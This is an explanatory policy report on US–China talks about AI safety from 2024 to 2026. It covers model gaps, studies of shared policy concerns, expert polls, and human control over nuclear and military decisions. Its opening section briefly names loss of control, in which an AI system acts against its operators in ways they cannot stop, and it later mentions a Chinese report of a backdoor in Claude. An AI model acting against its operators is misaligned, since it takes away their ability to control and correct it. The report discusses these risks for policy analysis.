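# Where the United States and China could cooperate on AI safety, and how responsibility is divided between them

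## The two governments, their AI developers and the talks so far

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The American government wants to keep its companies ahead, and the Chinese government wants to catch up. Since 2024 officials of the two countries have met, with a long break in between, to discuss dangers that neither government can prevent on its own. One is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Another is the use of AI by non-state actors, meaning people or groups not acting for a government, such as criminal gangs or terrorist organisations. A third is that one government could mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack by the other. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in May, September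 and November 2026, and AI came up each time.

### Who builds the models

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as his country's leading AI developers in a May 2026 television interview, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduced. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build models at or near that level. The best American models are mostly closed, meaning that the company does not release the trained parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves) and customers use the model through an app or a paid connection.

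DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are among China's leading AI developers. Their best models are mostly open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. The difference between the two countries is not absolute, since OpenAI and Meta have published the weights of some models and Alibaba has kept some of its strongest ones closed.

The difference between closed and open-weight models matters for anyone who wants a government to answer for what its companies release. A company with a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It can also keep the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos so that hackers could not exploit it, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. But outsiders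 can examine such a model for themselves, and no foreign company can switch it off.

### How far apart the models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. The estimate groups models by how they are released, so American open-weight models count as open and closed Chinese models count as closed. People often read it as the gap between China and the United States, and it is a usable rough proxy for that, because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are mostly American.

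In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models, evaluated Chinese models directly and estimated that two of them were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, which test skills such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. This is limited evidence because it covers only two models and one field. A country half a year behind in hacking could be much closer, or much further behind, in biology or mathematics.

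Both figures measure how long a follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Four months is a larger gap when the leader is improving faster, so a constant lag can hide a growing difference in what the models can do. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese companies do, comparing released models will make the two countries' laboratories look closer than they are. Still, if lags of this size persist, an ability that appears first in a closed American model will probably appear within a year in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

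American officials tend to describe their country's AI lead over China in general terms rather than in months. Trump told Fox News in May that the United States was "leading by a lot". Bessent said in the same week that the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had a very advanced industry. In November he called the "substantial lead" of the American laboratories a shield against foreign AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reported. These descriptions should not be treated as measurements, because they would fit a lag of six months as well as one of several years.

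Bessent said in an interview that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). American export controls target that weakness by restricting China's ability to buy or access advanced chips and the machines that make them. A shortage of chips tends to lengthen a follower's lag in AI models, but distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, can shorten it. This is part of the reason a country can be years behind in hardware but months behind in models.

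### The official talks

The two governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account, the meeting was chaired by Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, for China, and by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council for the United States. Each government published its own summary, and both the American complaint about misuse of AI and the Chinese complaint about chip restrictions were made public. Geopolitechs found that the meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules, and judged that it had mostly served to establish a channel for talks.

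In November 2024 Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing that understanding. The timing is consistent with this, but it is hard to tell how much a single session contributed to an understanding the presidents reached six months later.

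AI Safety China reports that U.S. and Chinese officials did not formally discuss the risks of AI for two years after the Geneva talks. Many observers expected Trump's return to office to revive the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, but his government stayed lukewarm, and the two countries' bargaining over AI was mainly about chips.

The talks restarted with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. On 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a broader agenda, a "race to the top" on safety. Trump sounded unsure. He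 told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but found it "a little hard" to propose them while the countries were competing.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took a little over four months to start. By 21 September he was calling a meeting with Chinese officials on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Three days later, the Chinese commerce ministry described the AI part as the two sides' "first dialogue" under their economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva more than two years earlier.

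According to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired the September session. The talks had therefore passed from diplomats and national-security staff to the officials who also handle trade, and a vice premier rather than a department head now led the Chinese side.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, lists the results on AI: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The headline's "establish" can mislead, because the presidents had agreed to the dialogue in May and their deputies had already held a session. The incident channel was new. It is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of one side misreading the other without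 limiting either side's forces or technology. The governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Meanwhile, American and Chinese experts had been meeting unofficially. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, described a loose network of meetings at think tanks and universities where they discuss the shared dangers of AI. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues. The participants are scholars, former officials and technical experts, who cannot make commitments on a government's behalf.

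On 10 November Bessent set out what he expected from the official dialogue. His list, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), includes an exchange of methods for testing advanced models and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Six days later the American government tightened its chip rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and the Chinese government threatened countermeasures.

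Trump and Xi nevertheless met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside that year's APEC summit. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the Chinese summary called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. The next day Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The public therefore knows of it only from Bessent, a participant speaking for the US side. The Chinese summary supports human control of AI in general but does not confirm the military terms.

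The presidents' teams also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether officials can turn the leaders' earlier agreements into working arrangements. The incident channel did not yet meet that standard in November, because its scope and operation were still unclear.

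The press reports also do not establish what happened with the round due in November. UDN wrote that both sides had confirmed the 27th as the date and were preparing the session within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri on what the dialogue should take up next, carried a note that the round was due that month. Both appeared before the 27th, so neither can show whether the delegations met, who led them or what they published. Establishing that would require an official statement from one of the governments. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026) dates to 14–15 December.

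### Two names for one dialogue

The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. A newcomer could conclude that the Americans want to discuss something narrower, since researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. Bessent applies the term to the models that companies sell today and to software that armed forces might use, and VOA tells its readers that SI is what is commonly known as AI. Chinese officials still use "artificial intelligence", as they did in Geneva in 2024 and in the announcement of May 2026. The difference probably comes from the American change of vocabulary, and there is little sign that the two sides disagree about the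 subject. CBS News reported that the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report of the same day. Perhaps Xi accepted "super intelligence" as the American name without adopting it for his own government, which would fit the published wording. The choice of name could matter if the two sides ever wrote a binding text, because they would have to define which systems it covers.

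### Three ways of dividing responsibility

Proposals for cooperation tend to divide responsibility between the two countries in one of three ways. The first is a reciprocal obligation, which binds both states equally and at the same time, so that neither has to move before the other. Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity" (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), though he was talking about the relationship as a whole. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put reciprocity first among her conditions for cooperation on AI. She was discussing exchanges of incident reports and testing methods, and warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into American frameworks. The second is the greater responsibility of the leading state, under which the country with the most advanced models should disclose, restrain itself or pay before the other does, or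 to a greater extent. The third makes each state answer for its own developers. The American government would then be accountable mainly for closed models and the Chinese government mainly for open-weight ones, so their duties would differ. Abiri's suggestion that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system could fit this third approach, but it could equally become an identical rule for both countries. Whichever division the governments choose, each will want verification, a way to check that the other is keeping its commitment, and a promise about testing inside a company is harder to check than one about a model that anyone can download.

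## What the two countries' policy documents have in common

Before the United States and China can divide responsibility for reducing a danger, they have to agree that it is worth reducing. One way to find such dangers is to compare the two countries' policy documents. A team of eight researchers did this and published the results twice in 2025. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke et al., January 2025) makes recommendations for future talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., May 2025) presents the comparison as an academic paper.

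### How the researchers compared the documents

The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They chose important primary texts, both government policies and rules that AI companies wrote for themselves. They worked in the original languages, which removes a common source of error. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator into English has to pick one.

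They then coded the texts, labeling the subjects in each document with terms from a fixed list. They adapted the list from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of laws and policies on AI. Some labels stood for risks and others for ways of governing AI. A label that applied to documents from both countries indicated possible common ground.

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong or moderate overlap on several labels. Documents from both countries expressed concern about the transparency of algorithms (how far outsiders can see why a system produces a given result) and the reliability of systems. They also favoured giving many kinds of groups a part in governing AI, and treated AI itself as a way to improve safety.

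Some of this overlap would probably exist between almost any two countries, since governments generally favour reliable systems. The study covers only China and the United States, so it can't show how much of the agreement is particular to them.

The uneven size of the two sets also matters, mostly for subjects that seem to be missing. If one document in ten mentioned some risk, and the researchers had picked documents at random, a set of 14 would miss that risk about 23 percent of the time and a set of 30 about 4 percent of the time. A subject's absence from the 14 American documents is therefore weaker evidence than its absence from the 30 Chinese ones. The paper also doesn't report how often two readers chose the same label for the same passage, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on individual judgement.

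A more basic problem is that a label records only that a subject came up, which reveals little about what a government would give up for it. A ministry can mention reliability in every paper it issues without giving anything up. A subject that matters more to it, such as how its armed forces plan to use AI, may hardly appear in public documents.

The sample is also out of date. The researchers gathered it a month before the Geneva talks of May 2024, and the American half relies on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day the policy paper came out.

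Anyone repeating the exercise now would start from different texts. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes several of them. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. By her account, the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum in June 2026 that treat AI safety as a matter of national security and emphasize cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, military uses and the evaluation of frontier models. In July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to safety, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

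### Where the wording matches and where the meaning differs

These newer texts overlap most on misuse by third parties. The American documents from June list the malicious use of advanced AI among the risks to manage. The chair's statement at the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organisations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks. Because both governments are describing harm by third parties, neither has to accuse the other or admit fault.

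Both countries' policy documents cover testing, but the tests have different purposes. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, partly out of concern that such models could help someone make a biological weapon. China's interim rules on generative AI, from the same year, require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion, and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". If officials from the two countries compared test results, they would find that they had measured different things.

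In another example, Xi asked in his July speech for AI that is "secure and controllable", wording that an American safety researcher would probably agree with. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* in 2026 as a fellow at GovAI, a research group on AI policy. Kimmel warns that words like "security" and "controllability" may refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's own technology industry and national security from foreign threats. If "controllable" partly means that no foreign supplier can interfere with a system, a Chinese company could meet the standard by replacing American parts, without making its model any easier to stop.

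Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries of the May summit and found that Washington used the phrase "strategic stability" to promote deals, while Beijing used it to promote a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It allowed both presidents to claim success. An exchange of testing methods could not be this ambiguous, because engineers on both sides would have to run the same procedure and agree on which results count as failures.

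Experts have been working to clarify terminology for some time. In May, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) listed this among the subjects of Track II dialogues, alongside loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks. Comparing documents cannot replace this work, although it is slow.

### From a shared concern to a negotiable topic

Two governments share a concern when both say they want to avoid the same harm. The topic is negotiable only if their officials could also exchange or promise something about it on terms both sides would accept. Policy documents are decent evidence of shared concerns but much weaker evidence of negotiable topics, because acceptable terms depend on military secrets, commercial advantage and the state of the relationship at the time.

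The 2015 agreement on cyber theft shows that shared wording does not guarantee lasting cooperation. During Xi's state visit that year, both governments promised in writing, in identical words, not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets with the intent of helping their own companies. Kimmel calls the deal short-lived and unenforceable, since neither government trusted the other to judge anyone's intent.

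Siddiqui and colleagues tried to allow for this in their policy paper by leaving out topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions between the two countries. Their published summary does not name the topics. Two subjects that Kimmel discusses, export controls and censorship, would fit the description. Kimmel argues that export controls should stay in the economic channels where officials already discuss them, and expects the two governments never to agree on censorship.

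After this filter the policy paper makes four recommendations, each for a different set of people:

- The two governments should strengthen their official dialogue on national security issues. These include testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping such capabilities from spreading to non-state actors.
- Governments and companies should explore talks on technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They could use an existing standards body or set up a new forum.
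- International industry groups should consider admitting Chinese companies to their discussions or opening a separate track with them, particularly on content provenance, meaning ways to show where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it.
- Track II dialogues should take up new approaches to safety and governance, especially where Chinese and American views may already be close.

Three of the four proposals would give both countries the same duties. The exception is the proposal on industry groups, where the existing members would have to act first by letting Chinese companies in. But the same duty can burden one country more than the other. An honest exchange about dangerous capabilities would reveal more about the country with the more dangerous models, which at present is probably the United States.

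### Which of the topics reached the official agenda

The 2026 talks matched the first recommendation most closely, at least in American descriptions of them. The researchers had given two examples of topics for official talks, and both match aims Bessent has stated: keeping powerful models from non-state actors and, as The Straits Times reported, exchanging ways to test models before release.

The Chinese government has confirmed less. Its May announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned promoting AI development and improving AI governance but named no specific risk. The September notice from Xinhua was just as general, except about the incident channel. So only the American side has described misuse by non-state actors and model testing as part of the agenda, though China could still say that both fall under the "risks" it agreed to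 discuss.

Neither Bessent's November list nor the Xinhua notices mention technical standards bodies or content provenance. The fourth recommendation was not meant for governments, and experts outside government have been doing something similar for years. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the think tank's long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University has explored new issues before either government had a full position on them.

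Meanwhile, the official talks included the sensitive subjects. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection and the risks of frontier models to top the September agenda. Global Times reported that the same round of consultations also dealt with tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment. Researchers can leave these subjects off a list of topics for cooperation, but the officials who discuss AI safety may still have to bargain over them in the same week.

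### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel's poll of September 2026 comes closer to measuring what is negotiable. Thirteen people rated twelve possible topics, some of them from the document study, from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value in reducing serious risks. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress despite all the ways such talks fail. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety or take part in Track II dialogues.

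Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable. The former officials, however, rated only two of the twelve above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

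Together, these results mean that the former officials gave talks on non-state actors no better than an even chance, even though the topic ranked near the top overall. The poll was small, Kimmel found the participants through professional connections and referrals, and those with experience of official talks had all taken part on the American side. Still, unlike policy documents, the poll includes the opinions of people who have seen agreed wording fail in practice.

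Their caution may have as much to do with organisation as with mistrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has an institutional structure that combines the ability to evaluate models, authority over national security and diplomatic skill. Xiao describes a related "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge while governments hold the power to decide. Kimmel suggests that the American government could narrow the gap by inviting public comments before the talks, as it did when designing a new trade board with China.

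### Xiao Qian's three groups of topics

In her September article, Xiao started from the risks and asked where cooperation would be practical. She borrowed three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks, meaning harms that spread through a whole society. Her wording implied an order of difficulty, though she did not rank them explicitly.

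Xiao thinks systemic risks may be "the least politically sensitive area" and so the easiest place for the two governments to show goodwill. She reasons that both countries worry about protecting children from harm by AI, and both face changes in jobs, retraining and education that directly affect ordinary people. The governments could discuss these issues without discussing weapons or the inner workings of a leading model.

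Both countries face these problems, but each can mostly handle them on its own. China can protect its children from a harmful chatbot without help from Washington, and the United States can retrain its own workers. Some products do cross the border, and the two governments could still compare experiences. Such talks would give officials practice in working together but would do little by themselves about the dangers that neither government can prevent alone.

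Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the "most promising" area for early cooperation. Her examples include protected categories of critical infrastructure, a voluntary list of AI-enabled cyber activities that both countries would regard as unacceptable, and joint work against fraud. Experts already discuss many of these questions in unofficial meetings, so she believes the main obstacles are political. She also advises both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks.

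Cooperation also faces a technical obstacle. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or disclose capabilities by accident. Experts have to describe dangerous abilities to one another in order to agree on which ones criminals must never get.

Malfunction appears to be the hardest of the three, although Xiao sees room for agreement on testing methods, incident reports and responsible release. She proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly. She also wants safe venues, online or in third countries, because researchers need to know that taking part will not cause trouble for their employers or make later travel harder. Reporting faults is delicate between rival companies and governments because a report about the other side's model is also an accusation. In one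 episode she describes, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model from internal use.

Researchers at Tsinghua expressed views similar to Xiao's after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In an article that the think tank CSIS translated, they argued that talks on social problems and on fighting crime and terrorism would be more fruitful than talks on defence. Xiao writes as a scholar, and her list is not the Chinese government's. She notes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to propose most of the items. She wrote in May that both countries have a responsibility to reduce the risks, but she asked only Washington to change its mindset.

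The document study sorts topics by who should discuss them, whereas Xiao sorts them mainly by how politically easy they are. The last column of the table shows what the two governments had announced by November 2026.

| Topic | Siddiqui and colleagues | Xiao | Official agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to children, job loss | Outside the four recommendations | Easiest politically | No specific mention |
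| Misuse by non-state actors | Official talks | Most promising for early cooperation | Bessent named it in May |
| Testing and malfunction of advanced models | Official talks and standards bodies | Room for agreement, but needs protected technical contact | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
| Content provenance | Industry groups | Part of the work against non-state misuse | No specific mention |
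| Warnings about incidents | Outside the four recommendations | Start with emergency contact points | Both governments agreed to a channel |

The incident channel is the only specific item in the table that both governments have publicly confirmed, but it was not among the document study's main recommendations. One likely reason it succeeded is that the governments could announce it without revealing anything or settling a definition. Those difficulties come later, when officials have to decide what counts as an incident.

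## Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons and military decisions

Presidents Biden and Xi reached an understanding in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. Bessent said in a television interview that Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in November 2026 on human control of military actions.

### The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons

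Biden and Xi agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary echoed this. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", a phrase too vague to rule anything out.

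China had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), a report from American public radio. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important first step. The United States had spent months pressing China to discuss nuclear arms, and an earlier round of official talks had stalled.

The origin of the understanding is less clear. AI Safety China credits the Geneva talks of May 2024, but Asia Financial reported that those talks were not believed to have addressed nuclear decisions. If so, the two governments probably reached the understanding through other contacts.

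The wording Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is one step in a government's nuclear command, control and communications system, or NC3, which also includes the sensors that detect an attack, the staff who assess it, and the links that carry orders to the missile crews. Both countries remain free under the agreement to use AI in all the other steps.

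### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the 2026 understanding in three ways in a single CNBC interview, according to a Reuters (2026) report carried by AsiaOne. He first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then ruled out AI being "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision that involves AI, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. Bessent was answering questions on television, so his wording may differ from the presidents'.

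The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which does not mention weapons. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this statement to Xi alone but reports the planned action plan on relations as something "the two sides agreed", so the account does not present even the general principle as a joint commitment.

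In Xinhua's longer Chinese-language version, Trump names super intelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as a field for more cooperation, but again there is no military pledge. Xi had used nearly the same words about human control in Washington in September, according to Xinhua's Chinese account of that meeting. His sentence in Shenzhen therefore looks like a standing Chinese position and is poor evidence of a new agreement that day.

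| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The official summary echoed the nuclear point |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Bessent: a human involved in every "major military operation" | Xi: AI "always remains under human control"; no mention of weapons |

The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting leave out the military point but do not deny it, and a Chinese official may have confirmed it elsewhere. Chinese officials may think the general principle already covers weapons, or Bessent may have taken a general remark more specifically than Xi intended. The White House had not answered The Epoch Times' request for more detail when the newspaper published its report (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

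On the same day, Trump and Xi also approved a declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The three leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 principle and add Russia's commitment to it.

Some reports also credit the two presidents with agreeing on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and added that they "didn't get into the definition". This is weaker than the headline's claim that the two leaders agreed on guardrails. At the White House the next day, Trump used a different phrase, "joint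 guardrails". His public remarks are the only official source for either phrase. Neither appears in Xinhua's accounts of the meeting, and Trump did not tie either one to weapons.

### What "human involvement" would cover

Taken literally, Bessent's broadest version would forbid equipment that navies have used for decades, such as guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a crew might react too slowly. Neither the US nor the Chinese navy is likely to give these up, so any workable agreement would have to cover only "major" actions. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out, the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough.

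The United States and China could define "major" by type of weapon, such as by listing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Officers would find such a list easy to apply, but it would miss a drone that sinks a single patrol boat near Taiwan, even though the sinking could start a war. A definition based on consequences would include the drone if someone foresaw those consequences before it fired.

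Even a clear definition would leave much of military AI unrestricted. Decision-support software, which sorts intelligence, ranks targets or recommends a course of action, leaves the final choice to a person, so it satisfies all three of Bessent's versions even if that person approves every recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

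Autonomous weapons raise a different problem because, once activated, they can select and attack targets without further human action. If an officer sends a thousand autonomous drones into an area, a human has launched the operation, but the drones' software picks the individual targets. Bessent's last version would allow this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, by contrast, called in November for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

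Meanwhile, on 30 September, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to extend the American armed forces' use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. Such a command could comply with the understanding as Bessent described it, as long as people order the missions.

In cyber operations, it can be hard to tell in advance whether an action will have major consequences. For example, a program might detect an intrusion and automatically disable the computer it came from, which its operators may regard as routine defence. But if the attacker was working through a computer that also controls a power grid, the program could cut off electricity to a city, and its operators would only find out afterwards.

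### A false alarm with a human present

AI could undermine the 2024 understanding without breaking it, most easily through its use in early warning. In a hypothetical but realistic case, a country uses AI to combine satellite and radar data and report missile attacks.

One night the system reports missiles that will hit the capital in ten minutes. Staff need four minutes to check the equipment and reach the president. An order to launch needs three minutes to reach the missile crews, which leaves the president three minutes to decide. A ground radar that does not depend on the AI could show whether the missiles exist, but not until eight minutes after the alarm, one minute after the president has to decide.

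If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, so the country has kept the 2024 promise and all three versions of the 2026 one. But the president knew only what the system reported about the supposed attack, and had no way to check whether it was true.

The danger remains even if a warning system is very accurate. Suppose it raises a false alarm on one night in 10,000 and never misses a real attack. If a real attack comes on one night in a million, a million nights bring about 100 false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm has roughly a 1 percent chance of being real. During a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given night might be one in a thousand. In 10,000 such nights there would be about ten real attacks and one false alarm, so an alarm would be about 91 percent likely to be real.

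So the right response depends heavily on the political situation, and the president may know far more about that situation than the software takes into account. That is a good reason to have a human in charge. But the president needs enough time to weigh the situation, and staff who explain that "99.99 percent accurate" does not mean that an alarm is 99.99 percent likely to be true.

A government could deal with this by forbidding a launch until ground radar confirms the AI's warning. If the attack were real, the country might lose some of its missiles on the ground while it waited. It can accept that risk more easily if enough of its forces, such as those on submarines, would survive to retaliate.

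China's official policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, but this gives limited protection against a false alarm, because leaders who believed the alarm would think they were retaliating. The Pentagon expected China to keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial. Leaders whose forces can launch quickly can act on a warning before anyone has confirmed it. The United States has the same problem if a president might launch on warning.

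### Whether the understandings are worth having

The first argument for them is that neither government has to give up a capability it wants, since hardly any president or general wants a machine to be able to start a nuclear war by itself. This may help explain why nuclear risk was one of only two topics that the former American officials in Kimmel's poll rated above 50 percent for feasibility.

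Both understandings largely restate earlier American policy, so they probably change little for the United States. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration had already committed itself to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2024 statement did more on the Chinese side, since China had not said this before.

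Its value may also grow. If AI becomes much better at reading warning data, some officers will argue that the human is the slowest and least reliable part of the system. Their opponents will have a stronger case if their president has promised another nuclear power to keep a human in the system, because a government can more easily drop a policy it set for itself. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and skills as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress has not passed them, as Frudd noted.

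But a promise can become a norm only if other people know what was promised. Officials can quote the 2024 sentence, but not the 2026 understanding, because it exists in three American versions and no agreed one. The two governments could easily fix this by publishing one joint sentence. They did not do so at their summit, which is some evidence that they agree on less than Bessent suggested.

Critics can also point out that nobody can check whether either country keeps its word. Inspectors would need access to some of each government's most secret systems, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Daryl Kimball, director of the US-based Arms Control Association, said of the three-way declaration that "we need much more than rhetoric" (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). He was talking about disarmament,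 but his complaint applies at least as well to an unwritten pledge on AI.

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons can do some good even without verification, because a government would gain little by secretly breaking it. A government might want an automatic system to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, but such a system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so building it secretly would achieve little. Each government also has its own reasons to fear a machine's mistake.

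In conventional war, by contrast, a side that secretly removes humans from its decisions might win battles by being faster. In the interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* (Hass and Chan, May 2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings said that neither side was likely to accept binding limits that could constrain its own capabilities. He worried about an arms race in which both countries rush AI into military operations at the expense of human oversight. An unwritten pledge does little to relieve that pressure on commanders, because they cannot know whether the other side is keeping it. On present evidence, the 2024 understanding is modest but useful, while the 2026 one is closer to a statement of intent.

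### Chinese proposals for further limits

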